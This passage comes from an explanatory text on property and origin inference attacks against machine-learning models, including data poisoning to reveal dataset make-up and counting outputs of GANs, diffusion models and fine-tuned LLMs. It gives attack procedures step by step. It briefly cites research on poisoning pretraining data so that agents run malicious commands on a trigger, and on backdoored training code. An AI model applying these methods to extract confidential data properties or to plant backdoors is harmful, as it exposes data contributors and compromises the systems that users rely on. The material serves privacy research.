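Even when a test has a low error rate, most of its positive results can be false if few of the candidates contributed data. Suppose a tester checks 1,000 clinics, of which 10 contributed. The test detects 90% of contributors (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of non-contributors (its specificity). On average, it will flag 9 contributors and 99 non-contributors.

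| | Test positive | Test negative |
|---|---|---|
| 10 clinics that contributed | 9 | 1 |
| 990 clinics that did not | 99 | 891 |

Nine of the 108 positive results are correct, or about 8%. The test is far more useful for ruling out clinics as contributors, since only 1 of the 892 negative results is wrong.

A positive result is more likely to be correct when there was already reason to suspect the clinic. A positive result from this test multiplies the odds that a clinic contributed by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Odds of 1 to 99 become 9 to 99, which is the 8% above. If leaked emails had already put the probability that a particular clinic contributed at 50%, a positive result would raise it to 90%. Song and Shmatikov tested equal numbers of contributors and non-contributors, so the share of their positive results that were correct applies when the odds are even before the test. That share would be much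 lower in a search through thousands of people, few of whom contributed.

Lowering the false-positive rate helps most. If the test cleared 99% of non-contributors and still detected 90% of contributors, about 48% of its positive results would be true. *Anchored or Drifting* (Łapacz and Pawlak, 2026) evaluates tests of individual records by how many training records they detect while wrongly flagging only 1% of the others. Its method feeds a generative model's output back into the model several times and measures how much it changes, because training examples tend to change less than new ones. Adding this measurement to existing tests raised the detection rate at the 1% limit in 118 of 122 combinations of test and model, and roughly doubled it for the weakest tests.

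A second test would help in the same way if its errors were independent of the first test's. About 8 contributors and 10 non-contributors would then pass both of the original 90% tests, so 45% of the clinics that passed both would be contributors. But a clinic that passed because it resembles a real contributor will probably pass again, even if the tester submits many more of its records.

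## Why a model carries traces of its dataset's make-up

Even a model that learned its task perfectly could reveal the make-up of its training data. Suppose that among a hospital's patients of a certain age, 10% of women and 30% of men have a disease, and that sex is not one of the model's inputs. The best score the model can give a patient of that age is the average disease rate among patients of that age in its training data. That average is 20% if half of them were women and 26% if a fifth were. Anyone who knows the rates for women and men can use the score to work out the share of women among those training patients.

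The first of three causes of leakage that Hartmann and colleagues identify is a difference between the candidate distributions in the expected label for a given input, written E[Y|X]. Their example is a shop whose model predicts surfboard sales from the time of year. The model predicts higher sales in June if the customers live in the northern hemisphere and lower sales if they live in the southern. As in the earlier smoking example, this kind of leakage grows as the model improves.

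Making sex an input prevents this, because a perfect model would then return 10% for women and 30% for men whatever the mix. Hartmann and colleagues prove this for any property that is an input, provided that the candidates differ only in how many records have the property. Sex was an input in the census and hospital experiments, but the first cause could still explain the high accuracies there, because Suri and Evans kept the class balance fixed as they varied the share of women. If the two sexes have different rates of the label, doing so changes the rate within at least one sex.

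### Imperfect models

The other two causes can operate even when E[Y|X] is the same in both candidates. One is a wrong inductive bias, an assumption built into the model's design or training method that doesn't fit the data. Suppose a positive blood test raises the risk of disease by 40 percentage points in women and 10 in men, but the model can add only a single amount for both sexes. If the test is positive equally often in women and men, least-squares training sets that amount to the average effect across patients, which is 25 points when half of them are women and 16 when a fifth are. More records would only bring the model closer to these averages.

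Hartmann and colleagues prove the point with data that follow y = x + 1, plus noise, and a model that can only draw a line through the origin. Fitted at x-values of 1 and 3, the line has an average slope of 1.4. At 2 and 6, the slope is 1.2. (Their derivation multiplies by the scaling factor where it should divide, which reverses the direction of the change but not the conclusion.)

Finally, training data are finite, so the model learns rare groups less precisely. With 1,000 records, the hospital estimates the disease rate among women from 500 patients in one case and 200 in the other. If the true rate is 10%, the typical errors are 1.3 and 2.1 percentage points. A model whose scores for women are off by 5 points therefore probably had few women in its training data.

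Hartmann and colleagues note that both errors shrink to zero as the dataset grows. But the ratio between them doesn't change. With 100,000 records they would be 0.13 and 0.21 points, and an attacker who knew the true rate precisely enough could distinguish the two cases just as well. The larger hospital is protected because outsiders rarely know the true rate that precisely or see such precise scores.

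To isolate the causes, they ran experiments on artificial data. Each record had four random numbers as inputs and a label generated by a neural network with random weights. For each experiment, they trained 1,024 target models with the same architecture as the labelling network and attacked them through both queries and weights.

When the two candidates had slightly different labelling networks, larger differences made the attacks more accurate, and the attacks worked better against well-trained targets than poorly trained ones. When the candidates shared a labelling network and differed only in the average of their inputs, the poorly trained targets leaked more. In another test, increasing the training set from 512 to 2,048 records reduced leakage.

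A better fit can therefore raise or lower leakage, depending on which cause has the larger effect. However, the evidence on inductive bias is indirect. These target models had exactly the right architecture, and they fit badly because the experimenters stopped training them early. Models with a badly chosen architecture might behave differently.

### Correlation with the task

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model picks up a property only if it helps with the task by adding an artificial attribute to census and medical records. When the attribute was correlated with the label, their attack was right at least 89% of the time against models trained on one party's data. When it was correlated only with some of the other inputs, accuracy was between 48% and 67%, except in one case where the model had three inputs and accuracy reached 86%.

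When two parties pooled medical records to train a neural network, removing the attribute from the inputs raised the attack's accuracy from 74% to 98%. This fits the first cause especially well, because without the attribute the model had to average over the two groups, as in the example of the hospital that leaves out sex. The same change made no difference on the census records.

Real data are less tidy. Suri and colleagues chose four task-property pairs in the celebrity photographs to cover a range of correlations. The accuracies below are averages over ten comparisons, each between a 50% share and another share.

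| Model's task | Property | Correlation | KL attack | Reading the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth open or not | Wavy hair | About 0 | 62.1% | 86.1% |
| Smiling or not | Women | 0.14 | 85.3% | 68.4% |
| Male or female | Young people | 0.28 | 86.3% | 81.2% |
| Mouth open or not | High cheekbones | 0.42 | 76.7% | 88.6% |

Leakage doesn't rise smoothly with correlation across the four pairs, but four are too few to rule out a relationship, especially since the task changes too. Only the first and last rows share a task. In those rows, the KL attack did better on the correlated property, while reading the weights worked about equally well on both. This fits the earlier suggestion that a network can respond to hair without much effect on its answers. In a similar test, *Property Inference Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Parisot, Pejó and Spagnuelo, 2021) used the weights of mouth-detecting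 networks to tell, more often than chance, whether at least 70% of the training photographs showed men.

The hand X-rays allow a cleaner test, because swapping the task and the property leaves their correlation unchanged. The KL attack's accuracy averaged 94.5% when the model predicted age and the attacker inferred the share of girls, and 99.8% when the model predicted sex and the attacker inferred the share of younger children. With the same swap, the accuracy of the attack that read the model's weights fell from 95.2% to 75.2%.

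The second cause might explain why the sex classifiers leaked so much through their answers even though they were inaccurate. On the artificial data, poorly fitted models leaked more when the mix of inputs changed, and children's hands change a lot with age. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't explain why reading the weights became less effective.

A model can also leak a property that is only weakly correlated with the label, because other inputs can carry information about it. *Group Property Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports such leakage from models of social networks and medical papers. In data from Pokec, a social network, sex had a correlation of 0.81 with height.

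### Unequal errors between groups

Another possible explanation is that models treat groups unequally, so changing the mix of groups in the data changes the model. *Group Property Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* measures this on Facebook data by comparing the gradients (the signals that adjust a model's weights) from training with and without a given person. In one type of network, men had an average influence of 0.038 and women 0.017, but in another type, women had more influence than men.

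Models trained on differently composed graphs differed in average loss by at most 0.01, and a larger gap did not make the attack more accurate. The models' outputs still differed clearly, which is possible because effects on individual answers can cancel out in an average.

Naidu makes a stronger claim about unequal errors, offering a proof that the attacker's advantage can't exceed the gap between the model's error rates for different groups, multiplied by a measure of how much the groups' shares differ between the candidates. If the proof holds, a model with the same error rates for women and men would give the attacker no advantage.

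But the proof compares one model's answers on two populations, whereas the distinguishing game compares models trained on different populations. Suppose a model trained on 50% women detects 80% of sick patients of either sex, and a model trained on 20% women detects 90% of either sex, with the same rate of false alarms. Neither model performs differently for men and women, but an attacker with data on enough diagnosed patients could easily tell the two models apart.

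### Model size, training length and overfitting

One might expect larger models to leak more because they can store more. The evidence is mixed:

- Parisot and colleagues found leakage in all nine image networks they tried, from the simplest to the most complex.
- *SNAP* (2022) reports that an attack that also inserted records into the training data became more accurate when the target went from one layer to two.
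- In *Group Property Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, deeper networks leaked less, and with eight hidden layers one type leaked almost nothing.
- In their comparison of model types on census data, Suri and colleagues were more accurate against forests and linear models than against neural networks.

These results don't necessarily conflict. An attack can detect a property only if models trained on data with different values of that property differ more than models trained on data with the same value. A simple model may have to compromise between groups in a way that reveals the dataset's make-up, and it may also vary less from one training run to the next. A larger model can avoid this compromise and has more room to vary between runs.

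How much a model leaks about its dataset also depends on how long it is trained. Suri and colleagues attacked classifiers of celebrity photographs at different points in training to infer the share of women in the training data. Leakage was usually high after one epoch (a single pass through that data), even though the models needed several epochs to perform well. It then rose for a while, and fell once the models began to overfit, fitting their training records at the expense of new ones.

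Task accuracy also correlated with n_leaked, with a coefficient above 0.55. This is weaker evidence that better learning causes more leakage, because the comparison seems to include models trained with added noise as a defence. Such noise makes a target less like the attacker's shadow models. When the attacker trained shadow models with one form of this noise, the attack became more accurate than it was against ordinary models, although the noisy models were worse at their task.

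Membership inference generally becomes easier with overfitting, because it exploits the difference between a model's behaviour on its training records and on new ones. Property inference relies on what models have in common when they are trained on different samples with the same share of women. Suppose that changing this share moves the average score models give a patient by 0.02, while scores from models with the same share have a standard deviation of 0.01. If the scores are normally distributed, a cut-off halfway between the two averages identifies the share correctly 84% of the time. If overfitting makes each model depend more on its particular patients and raises the standard deviation to 0.04, the same method is right only 60% of the time.

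Overfitting a model to hide the share of women in its training data would therefore make individual patients easier to detect, while stopping after one epoch would leave the share exposed. However, inferring the share may become harder with overfitting partly because of how the attack was run. If the attacker's shadow models stopped training at the usual point while the target models continued, the shadow models would have become less similar to the targets.

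### Which causes reveal a source

All three causes can also reveal a source, if it is large enough. Hartmann and colleagues tested this with artificial data from four parties, each supplying 512 records. If the parties were hospitals, one input would be a cause of a disease and the other a laboratory reading that the disease affects. The parties differed only in how noisy their readings were, and the attacker tried to infer whether the noisiest party had contributed.

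A model that uses both inputs should rely less on the readings if that party contributed. If the stated noise levels are variances, the best linear weight on the reading falls from 0.40 without the party to 0.33 with it. As expected, the attacks worked much better against a model with both inputs than against one that used only the cause of the disease. The cause-only model still leaked a little. The experimenters attribute this to finite data, since the party's contribution raised the number of records from 1,536 to 2,048.

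A clinic that supplied only a few records would hardly change such a weight, but if its patients are unusual, the model may still do better on the clinic's other records. Suri, Kanani and colleagues (2022), in *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, trained a model to recognise handwritten characters by 1,750 people, each of whom supplied about 0.06% of the data. They queried it with other characters by the same people and with characters by people who had not contributed.

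The attack reached an F1 score of at least 0.85. This score combines the share of flagged people who had contributed with the share of contributors found, and flagging everyone in an evenly split group would give 0.67. Leakage was already high after two rounds of training, before the model had overfitted, so origin inference does not require overfitting. Memorised records can add to the evidence for origin inference, but they tend to obscure a property ratio. The attack did even better with the exact training images.

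The same approach failed when the sources were characters in Shakespeare's plays and the model predicted the next letter of their lines. The approach was right 50% of the time with new lines and 51% with lines from the training data. The model's loss was almost identical for characters with and without lines in the training data, probably because all the characters use letters in much the same way.

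## Attackers who contribute training data

In all the attacks so far, the attacker had no part in training the model. But trainers often take data from other people, and a contributor may want to learn about the rest of the dataset. Poisoning means placing chosen records in the training data to change how the model behaves. Attackers usually do it to make a model fail, but in *Property Inference from Poisoning*, Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar (2021) did it to make a model reveal a property ratio.

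In the main scenario, several small companies pool their emails to train a spam filter, and one of them adds doctored emails to learn how negative the others' messages are. If a company's internal emails turn more negative near the end of a quarter, it may be about to miss its targets. Cryptographic protection for the joint training doesn't prevent this attack, because it hides each company's records but can't check that they are genuine.

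Trainers who collect data from the internet know even less about who supplied it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes poisoning web-scale datasets as practical and inexpensive, for instance by buying expired domains that a dataset still refers to. Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Trained to betray* how poisoned datasets can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's commands. That work is about hijacking models, but someone who wanted to learn about the training data could insert data in the same ways.

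### Making the right answer depend on the ratio

Suppose two hospitals jointly train the disease classifier, and one wants to know whether 5% or 20% of the other's patients have diabetes. Diabetes is one of the model's inputs, and 30% of diabetic patients have the disease the model predicts. For simplicity, assume that all diabetic patients have identical inputs and that the model returns only a class. Predicting "no disease" for diabetic patients makes the fewest mistakes whether they are 5% or 20% of the patients, so an optimal model's predictions don't reveal their share.

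The attacker changes this by contributing invented diabetic patients, all labelled "disease", until they make up 5% of the training data. With 10,000 records in total, the counts are:

| | 5% of the clean records are diabetic | 20% of the clean records are diabetic |
|---|---|---|
| Clean diabetic records | 475 | 1,900 |
| Of those, labelled "disease" | about 143 | 570 |
| Added records, all labelled "disease" | 500 | 500 |
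| Share of all diabetic records labelled "disease" | 66% | 45% |
| Best answer for a diabetic patient | Disease | No disease |

The attacker now only has to submit a diabetic patient and read the answer.

In general, let p be the added records' share of the training data, t the share of clean records with the property, and r the chance that a clean record with the property is positive. After poisoning, the positive share among records with the property is

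(p + t(1 − p)r) / (p + t(1 − p))

This is above one half when t is below p / ((1 − p)(1 − 2r)), which is 13% in the example. The attacker has to choose p so that this cut-off falls between the two candidates. Doubling the added records to 10% of the data would raise the cut-off to 28%, and the model would predict "disease" in both cases.

Real diabetic patients differ in their other inputs, so r varies among them. With 5% poisoning and candidate shares of 5% and 20%, the model's answer differs between the two candidates for any diabetic patient whose chance of disease is below about 37%. When the property is common, genuine records with the property outnumber the added ones, and fewer patients are useful. To tell 30% from 70% with 10% poisoning, the attacker needs patients whose chance of disease is between about 31% and 42%. Chase and colleagues therefore imitate the rarer group, adding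 records without the property if the candidate shares add up to one or more. They always give the added records the label that is less common in the group they imitate.

They prove that the attack works against any learning algorithm that gets close enough to the lowest possible error on both clean and poisoned data, provided that enough suitable inputs exist, so a better algorithm leaks more reliably. The leak has the first of the three causes that Hartmann and colleagues identified, which is that the expected label for a given input differs between the candidates. Here, the attacker has created that difference.

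### Results on census records and email

An attacker doesn't know each input's r, so Chase and colleagues estimated it by training a collection of models on auxiliary data. They kept the inputs that between 30% and 70% of these models labelled "positive". They then trained shadow models on data that included the poison and fitted a linear meta-classifier to the labels the shadow models returned. Most targets were logistic regressions trained on 1,000 census records or 2,000 Enron emails. The attacker sent 1,000 queries in the census tests and 500 in the Enron tests.

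The table gives their census results beside those of an earlier attack that reads the weights.

| Property | Candidate shares | Weights, no poisoning | Labels, no poisoning | Labels, with poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random feature | 5% or 15% | 52% | 50% | 100% (5% poison) |
| Women | 40% or 60% | 96% | 61% | 99% (3% poison) |
| Black people | 10% or 25% | 95% | 55% | 97% (5% poison) |

The random feature is a yes-or-no column that the experimenters added, unrelated to income or anything else in the records. It doesn't help a model make predictions, and an attack that read the model's weights did barely better than guessing, even with 1,000 shadow models. With 50 poisoned records among 1,000, the label-only attack made no mistakes and needed only 100 shadow models. This test also isolates the property better than the other two, because changing the share of records marked "yes" changes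 nothing else about the data. In the other two tests, the share of high earners may have changed along with the share of women or of Black people.

The comparison somewhat favors poisoning, because the weight-reading attack was Ganju and colleagues' neuron-sorting version, which extracts less than their set-based version. But even a better weight-reading attack seems very unlikely to have found much trace of a random column.

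The model trained on the Enron emails was meant to detect spam. The attacker tried to tell whether a random feature was present in 30% or 70% of the emails, and whether 5% or 10% of them were negative in tone. The data had no labels for tone, so the experimenters used a standard sentiment-analysis tool to identify negative emails. Across the census and Enron tests, the attack was more than 90% accurate when about 10% or less of the training data was poisoned.

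More poisoning did not always make the attack more accurate. Accuracy on negative emails began to fall at a poisoning rate below 20%, the highest tested in that experiment, and accuracy on the Enron random feature began to fall at about 30%. If the attacker supplied all the training data, the model could reveal nothing about anyone else's records.

Deeper networks were harder to attack. When the target was trained on 1,000 census records, the attack's accuracy fell from 100% against a network with one hidden layer to 81% against one with five. It rose to 92% when the target had 10,000 records and the attacker had 1,000 shadow models instead of 600. Chase and colleagues expected this pattern from their theorem, because a deep network trained on few records is further from the best possible classifier. However, the last test increased both the records and the shadow models, so it doesn't show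 how much each contributed.

### Adding confidence scores

*SNAP* keeps the poisoning but replaces the meta-classifier with a comparison of confidence scores. The attack works as follows.

1. The attacker takes records that have the property and the majority label, here diabetic patients without the disease, changes their label to "disease", and contributes them.
2. The attacker trains a few shadow models for each candidate share, with the same poison included.
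3. The attacker queries the shadow models with other diabetic patients who don't have the disease, and converts each score to a logit, the logarithm of the odds of "disease".
4. The logits from each group of models roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one curve per candidate and finds the cut-off that separates the two best.
5. The attacker sends patients of the same kind to the target. If most of the logits are above the cut-off, the attacker guesses the smaller share.

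Counting records shows why the two curves separate. If a model's scores match the frequencies in its training data, poisoning adds the same amount to every such patient's odds:

new odds = old odds + p / (v(1 − p)t)

where v is the share of clean records with the property that have the majority label, 0.7 in the example. (*SNAP* prints a longer formula with an extra term, which appears to overcount the added records for patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. The shift is larger for the smaller share in both versions.) With 5% poisoning, the addition is 1.50 if 5% of the clean records are diabetic and 0.38 if 20% are. Take two diabetic patients to whom a clean model would give scores of 9% and 29%:

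| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 9% | 29% |
| Poisoned, 20% diabetic | 32% | 44% |
| Poisoned, 5% diabetic | 62% | 66% |

The scores rise more when diabetes is rarer, and the two patients' scores move closer together. Poisoning therefore moves the two curves farther apart and makes each one narrower.

The attack needed only four shadow models per candidate, because it estimates just the mean and spread of each curve and gets a data point from every patient it submits to a model. A meta-classifier gets only one training example from each shadow model. *SNAP* reports that its attack ran 56.5 times faster than that of Chase and colleagues. It could also detect smaller differences. With 0.4% poisoning, it could tell with 96% accuracy whether a property was present in 1% or 3.5% of US census records.

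*SNAP* compares its attack with the older one by Chase and colleagues at inferring the share of women in census data. With a logistic regression as the target and 3% poisoning, the new attack was right 91% of the time and the older one 57%. The 57% is odd because Chase and colleagues had reported 99% with the same amount of poison. They were distinguishing 40% women from 60%, whereas *SNAP* lists its candidates as 30% and 50%, but that difference alone hardly seems enough to explain the drop. The older attack may depend heavily on details such as the size of the training set.

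Another version of the attack targets models that return only labels. A label changes when the odds pass 1, so the attacker calculates an amount of poison that pushes the average patient's odds past 1 under the smaller share but not under the larger one. As in the diabetes example, too much poison flips the label under both shares.

#### Does the property occur at all?

*SNAP* also tested property existence, where the attacker decides whether a group is absent from the training data or makes up a given share of it. The tests used small groups in census data, including people born in Germany (absent, or 0.1% of the records) and people in protective services such as policing (absent, or 0.05%). With at most eight poisoned records, the attack was right more than 95% of the time.

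So few false records are enough because, if the group is absent, the model learns about it only from the attacker's records, and nothing contradicts their labels. If the group is present, genuine records also affect what the model learns. In a dataset of 20,000, a share of 0.05% is ten people, so eight false records are a large addition. The attacker does not need to know any real person's record, only what the records of group members typically look like. But the test only distinguishes "none" from a share chosen beforehand, so a dataset with a single German-born person could easily pass for one with none.

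An existence test can also serve as origin inference, but only if the inputs reveal the source. For example, if the pooled hospital records included the referring clinic, a partner could contribute a few false patient records that list another clinic and measure how strongly the model learned them.

#### Searching for the exact share

Because each test needs few shadow models, the attacker can test many guesses at the share of records that have the property. *SNAP* does this by binary search. The attacker trains a shadow model on data in which half the records have the property, plus the poison, and checks whether its logits fall in the same range as the target's. If they don't, the direction of the difference shows whether the true share is higher or lower, because poison shifts the logits more when the property is rare. The attacker then tries the middle of the remaining range, and repeats.

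Halving the range ten times narrows it to about a thousandth of its original width. In the experiments, the search needed at most 12 shadow models to return shares to a precision of 0.001. According to *SNAP*, earlier estimates needed thousands of models, and 20,000 in one case, for a precision of only 0.1. The 0.001 figure is the size of the search's final step, though, and doesn't guarantee that the answer is within 0.1 percentage points of the true share. If the target's scores are high for some other reason, such as a different training procedure, the search will return the wrong share with the same precision.

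### Supplying the training code

Developers also take code from outside, and an attacker who has written part of the training code may be able to copy the data outright. In *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) hid such an attack in a harmless-looking utility module. Before training starts, the module writes some of the training images into a subset of the model's parameters, then prevents the training algorithm from changing those parameters. The model learns its task with the remaining ones. Anyone who obtains the weights and knows which parameters to read can recover the images almost perfectly in under a second, even if the developer has compressed the model or trained it further. In a study, 93.3% of participants failed to notice the malicious code.

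*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) concerns a similar threat, in which compromised model code leaks secrets from the private data a company uses to fine-tune a language model.

These attacks are designed to steal records, but an attacker could also use the stolen records to estimate properties of the dataset. If the code stored 100 patients picked at random, the share of women among them would typically be within about 5 percentage points of the true share. The image attack requires the released weights, so an attacker with only query access couldn't use it.

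### How realistic the assumptions are

The amount of data an attacker must supply for poisoning is roughly proportional to how common the property is. For common properties, an attacker needs to supply a noticeable part of the dataset. One of five companies in a pool can easily provide 5% of the records, but a stranger planting web pages could never supply 5% of a web-scale dataset. Much smaller contributors can target rare properties. In a dataset of a million records, about 800 false ones would be enough, by the formula above, to tell whether 0.1% or 0.5% of the records have the property, if 30% of the records with the property are positive.

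Developers of language models can't rule out contributions of that relative size. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) poisoned 0.1% of a language model's training text, and the resulting agent ran a malicious command about 92% of the time when a trigger appeared. The attack still sometimes worked at 0.0005%. As with a group that is absent from the data, no genuine text contradicts the poison about a trigger, which makes the attack easier. We can therefore infer little from these results about how much poison an attacker would need to measure a common property.

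The attacker also has to control the labels. A partner hospital controls them because it submits its own diagnoses, and a reviewer controls them by giving a star rating with the text. If the trainer collects unlabelled records and has its own staff label them, the staff will label the false patients correctly and the attack as described will fail.

Someone who inspected the data might notice the poison, because a batch of diabetic patients who all have the disease is conspicuous when the usual rate is 30%. Chase and colleagues accept this, and claim only that the attack is hard to detect from the model's behaviour. The poisoned models did behave slightly differently. They flagged more cases, so they missed fewer real ones, but a somewhat smaller share of the cases they flagged were real. Inspection is hardest when parties train a model jointly under cryptographic protection, because they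 have agreed not to look at each other's records.

Both attacks assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm, the input fields, the model's architecture and the number of training records. This is reasonable for a partner in joint training, because every party has a right to know how its data will be used. It is much less reasonable for an outsider, who would struggle to work out what fraction of the training data their false records make up.

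The attacker's auxiliary data came from the same collections as the target's, as in the attacks without poisoning. Chase and colleagues leave removing this assumption to future work. If the relation between diabetes and the disease differs between a rival hospital's patients and the target's, the cut-off the rival calculates will be in the wrong place.

The attacker also has to choose the property before training begins, and testing several properties would take a separate batch of poisoned data for each. When more than two parties contribute data, the attacker learns only about the others' data combined. If ten companies train the spam filter, the attacker learns how negative the other nine companies' emails are on average, but not which companies the negative emails come from.

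## Estimating properties from what a generative model produces

An attacker has to interpret small shifts in a classifier's answers to learn the share of women in its training data. A generative model makes this easier because it produces new records that resemble its training data. Suppose the hospital trains a language model on messages from its patients, and outsiders can use it to generate new ones. An attacker can collect the generated messages, label each one by the patient's sex, and calculate the share from women.

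If the model writes 2,000 messages, of which 1,400 make the patient's sex clear and 910 describe women, the estimate is 910/1,400, or 65%. For an estimated share r̂ from n usable outputs, the standard error is

√( r̂(1 − r̂) / n )

which is about 1.3 percentage points here. Four times as many outputs would halve it. The attacker doesn't need shadow models or any knowledge of the model's design.

The standard error covers only chance variation in which messages the model writes. Any error that remains after many thousands of outputs is bias. Bias can arise if the model writes about women more or less often than its training data did, or if the discarded messages differ from the rest. For example, if 80% of the messages about women reveal the patient's sex but only 60% of those about men do, the estimate will be 57% women even when the model writes about both equally often.

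Labelling mistakes are another source of bias. If a share p of the outputs describe women, and the labeller recognises a share s of the women and a share t of the men, the attacker will count a share of

p·s + (1 − p)(1 − t)

If p = 30% and the labeller is right 80% of the time about both sexes, this gives 38%. An attacker who knows s and t can solve for p and get 30%. But the attacker has to measure s and t on real records, and the labeller may be more or less accurate on generated ones.

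### Counting faces

*Property Inference Attacks Against GANs* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to generative adversarial networks (GANs), then the most popular generative models. A GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish those images from real ones. The attacker sees only the generator's output.

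For each of five tasks, Zhou and colleagues trained 40 target models on data in which the property's share was 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 70%. They then estimated the share by labelling 20,000 outputs per model with a separate classifier. The average error was 2.4 points for the share of men among celebrities and 2.9 points for the share of high earners in census records. It was 9.7 points for the share of young people in a collection of Asian faces, not much better than the 12 points from always guessing 50%. The age classifier was right only about 80% of the time. If it was equally likely to mislabel young and older faces, this alone would produce an average error of about 5 points.

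Another test by Zhou and colleagues separates the classifier's bias from the generator's more clearly. They used a ready-made gender classifier that did poorly on the Asian faces. When 30% of the training photographs showed men, it labelled 56% of all the training photographs and 59% of the generated images as male. Only about 3 of the 29 points of error therefore came from the generator.

Zhou and colleagues also considered an attacker who can choose the random numbers that go into the generator but can get only a few outputs. This attacker trains 100 shadow GANs on data with known shares and searches for 100 inputs whose outputs, when labelled and counted, give the right share for as many of the shadow GANs as possible. The attacker then feeds the same inputs to the target. With fewer than about 150 outputs, this usually did better than random sampling, but not on the celebrity photographs,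 where the average error was 9.8 points. An estimate from 100 random outputs would be off by only about 4 points through chance.

An attacker can use the estimated share in other attacks. Zhou and colleagues added it to an existing membership inference attack on a GAN whose training photographs were 30% male, and the AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The modified attack is more likely to classify a photograph of a woman as a member because most members are women. This improves its guesses without revealing anything more about how the GAN responds to a particular photograph.

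### Diffusion models

Diffusion models have since replaced GANs in many uses. They generate an image or record by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. According to the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), *PriSampler* (Hu and Pang, 2023) contains the first comprehensive evaluation of property inference on diffusion models.

Hu and Pang began with models that generate tables, where counting is especially simple because each generated record states attributes such as the person's sex and age. They estimated 12 proportions in the training data of models trained on census, bank and heart-disease records. The errors ranged from 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points. For example, 25.2% of the bank's customers were in Germany, and the estimate was 25.7%. The estimates were too low for all three properties found in less than 10% of the records. The largest gap of the three was for smokers,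 who made up 8.8% of the heart-disease records and 7.8% of the generated ones.

For images, Hu and Pang trained 20 models on celebrity photographs of which 10% to 50% showed men. Their estimates of the share of men were off by 0 to 6.8 percentage points, averaging 1.0 for the most revealing type of model and 3.9 for the least revealing. Suri and Evans's attack, which reads a model's weights, was typically off by 17 points for classifiers trained on photographs from the same collection.

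The estimates settled after about 500 outputs. The remaining error was largely bias, either from the model or the labelling. For one model trained on equal numbers of men and women, the gender classifier labelled 46.4% of the outputs as men.

Hu and Pang also attacked one model at ten points during its training and found that the estimates generally became more accurate as the images improved. This is unsurprising because a generative model is trained to reproduce the distribution of its data, which includes the share of men. With a perfect generator, an attacker could learn the share of every property they could recognise in its output. Zhou and colleagues describe the properties they infer as unrelated to the model's purpose, but that claim is harder to defend for a face generator than for a smile classifier.

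### Does the property occur at all?

Counting the outputs that have a property works poorly when the property is rare. If one person appears in three of 30,000 training photographs, a faithful generator would show that person about once in 10,000 outputs, and the labeller would have to recognise the face. *Property Existence Inference against Generative Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore looks for partial resemblance, such as a generated face that has a real person's eyes but isn't a picture of that person.

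Their attack tests whether any training images had a given property, such as showing a particular person or model of car.

1. The attacker collects a few images with the property, called anchors, none of which need be in the training data.
2. A neural network that has learned to place images with the same property close together converts the anchors and about 10,000 generated images into lists of numbers.
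3. For each anchor, the attacker measures its similarity to every generated image. The attacker then adjusts these similarities, because some anchors resemble almost everything and some generated images resemble almost any photograph.
4. The attacker adds up the highest adjusted similarities for each anchor, and then adds up the anchors' totals to get one score for the property.
5. If the score is above a cut-off chosen with shadow models, the attacker concludes that the property occurred in the training data.

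Wang and colleagues tried this on six generative models for each of three image collections and compared it with a version of the counting method.

| Property | AUC, similarity | AUC, counting | Detected at 1% false positives, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of object (ImageNet) | 0.81–0.98 | 0.67–0.82 | 27–54% |
| Model of car (CompCars) | 0.95–0.97 | 0.66–0.87 | 17–89% |
| Person (CelebA-HQ) | 0.62–0.64 | 0.53–0.59 | 2–4% |

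The attack did far better on cars than on people. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of people absent from the training data, it found only 2% to 4% of those present, so a positive result would raise the odds that someone's photographs were in the data at most about fourfold. Wang and colleagues suggest this is probably because faces resemble each other more than cars do and because the attack had only three anchors per person. Adding anchors raised the AUC for people above 0.74, but beyond some number, further anchors lowered it.

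Training set size made little difference. As it grew from 5,000 to 30,000 faces, the AUC fell from 0.69 to 0.64 for a diffusion model and barely changed for the other types. Wang and colleagues conclude that the attack does not mainly depend on overfitting, which agrees with earlier results on recognising contributors from new samples of their handwriting.

They also tested whether they could tell which artists' work had been used to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They blanked out most of each painting, had the model fill it in, and compared the result with the original. The AUC was 0.75, but the two groups of artists it was measured on were makeshift. They couldn't look up which artists were in the training data, so they counted as present 100 artists whose style the model imitated closely when given their names. For the absent artists, they turned ordinary photographs into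 artificial oil paintings and grouped these by style. The model might fill in real paintings by artists it can imitate more faithfully than altered photographs for reasons unrelated to whether a particular artist was in its training data.

### Language models trained on medical conversations

A person's sex is harder to identify in generated text than in generated faces, because a patient's message may reveal it only through a phrase such as "my gynecologist". A language model also has much more knowledge from other sources, because developers pretrain it on a huge general collection of text before fine-tuning it on a smaller, specialised dataset. The attacker wants to know about the specialised dataset, but the outputs reflect both.

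*Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* introduced PropInfer, a benchmark for this problem built on ChatDoctor, a public collection of conversations between patients and doctors. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-1 and Llama-3 and the open research model Pythia, each with roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each model, they made nine datasets of 6,500 conversations: three with 30% women, three with 50% and three with 70%.

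They fine-tuned the models in two ways. A language model learns by assigning higher probability to the text it is trained on. If x is the patient's message and y is the doctor's reply, the probability of the whole conversation splits into two parts:

log P(x, y) = log P(x) + log P(y | x)

Training on whole conversations raises both terms, so the model learns what patients write as well as how doctors reply. Training on the answers alone raises only the second term. The model still takes the patient's message as input but isn't trained to predict it. Developers of a question-answering service might well choose this method, since the service only has to write the doctor's part. The share of women shows up mainly in the patients' messages, and therefore in the first term.

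#### The generation attack

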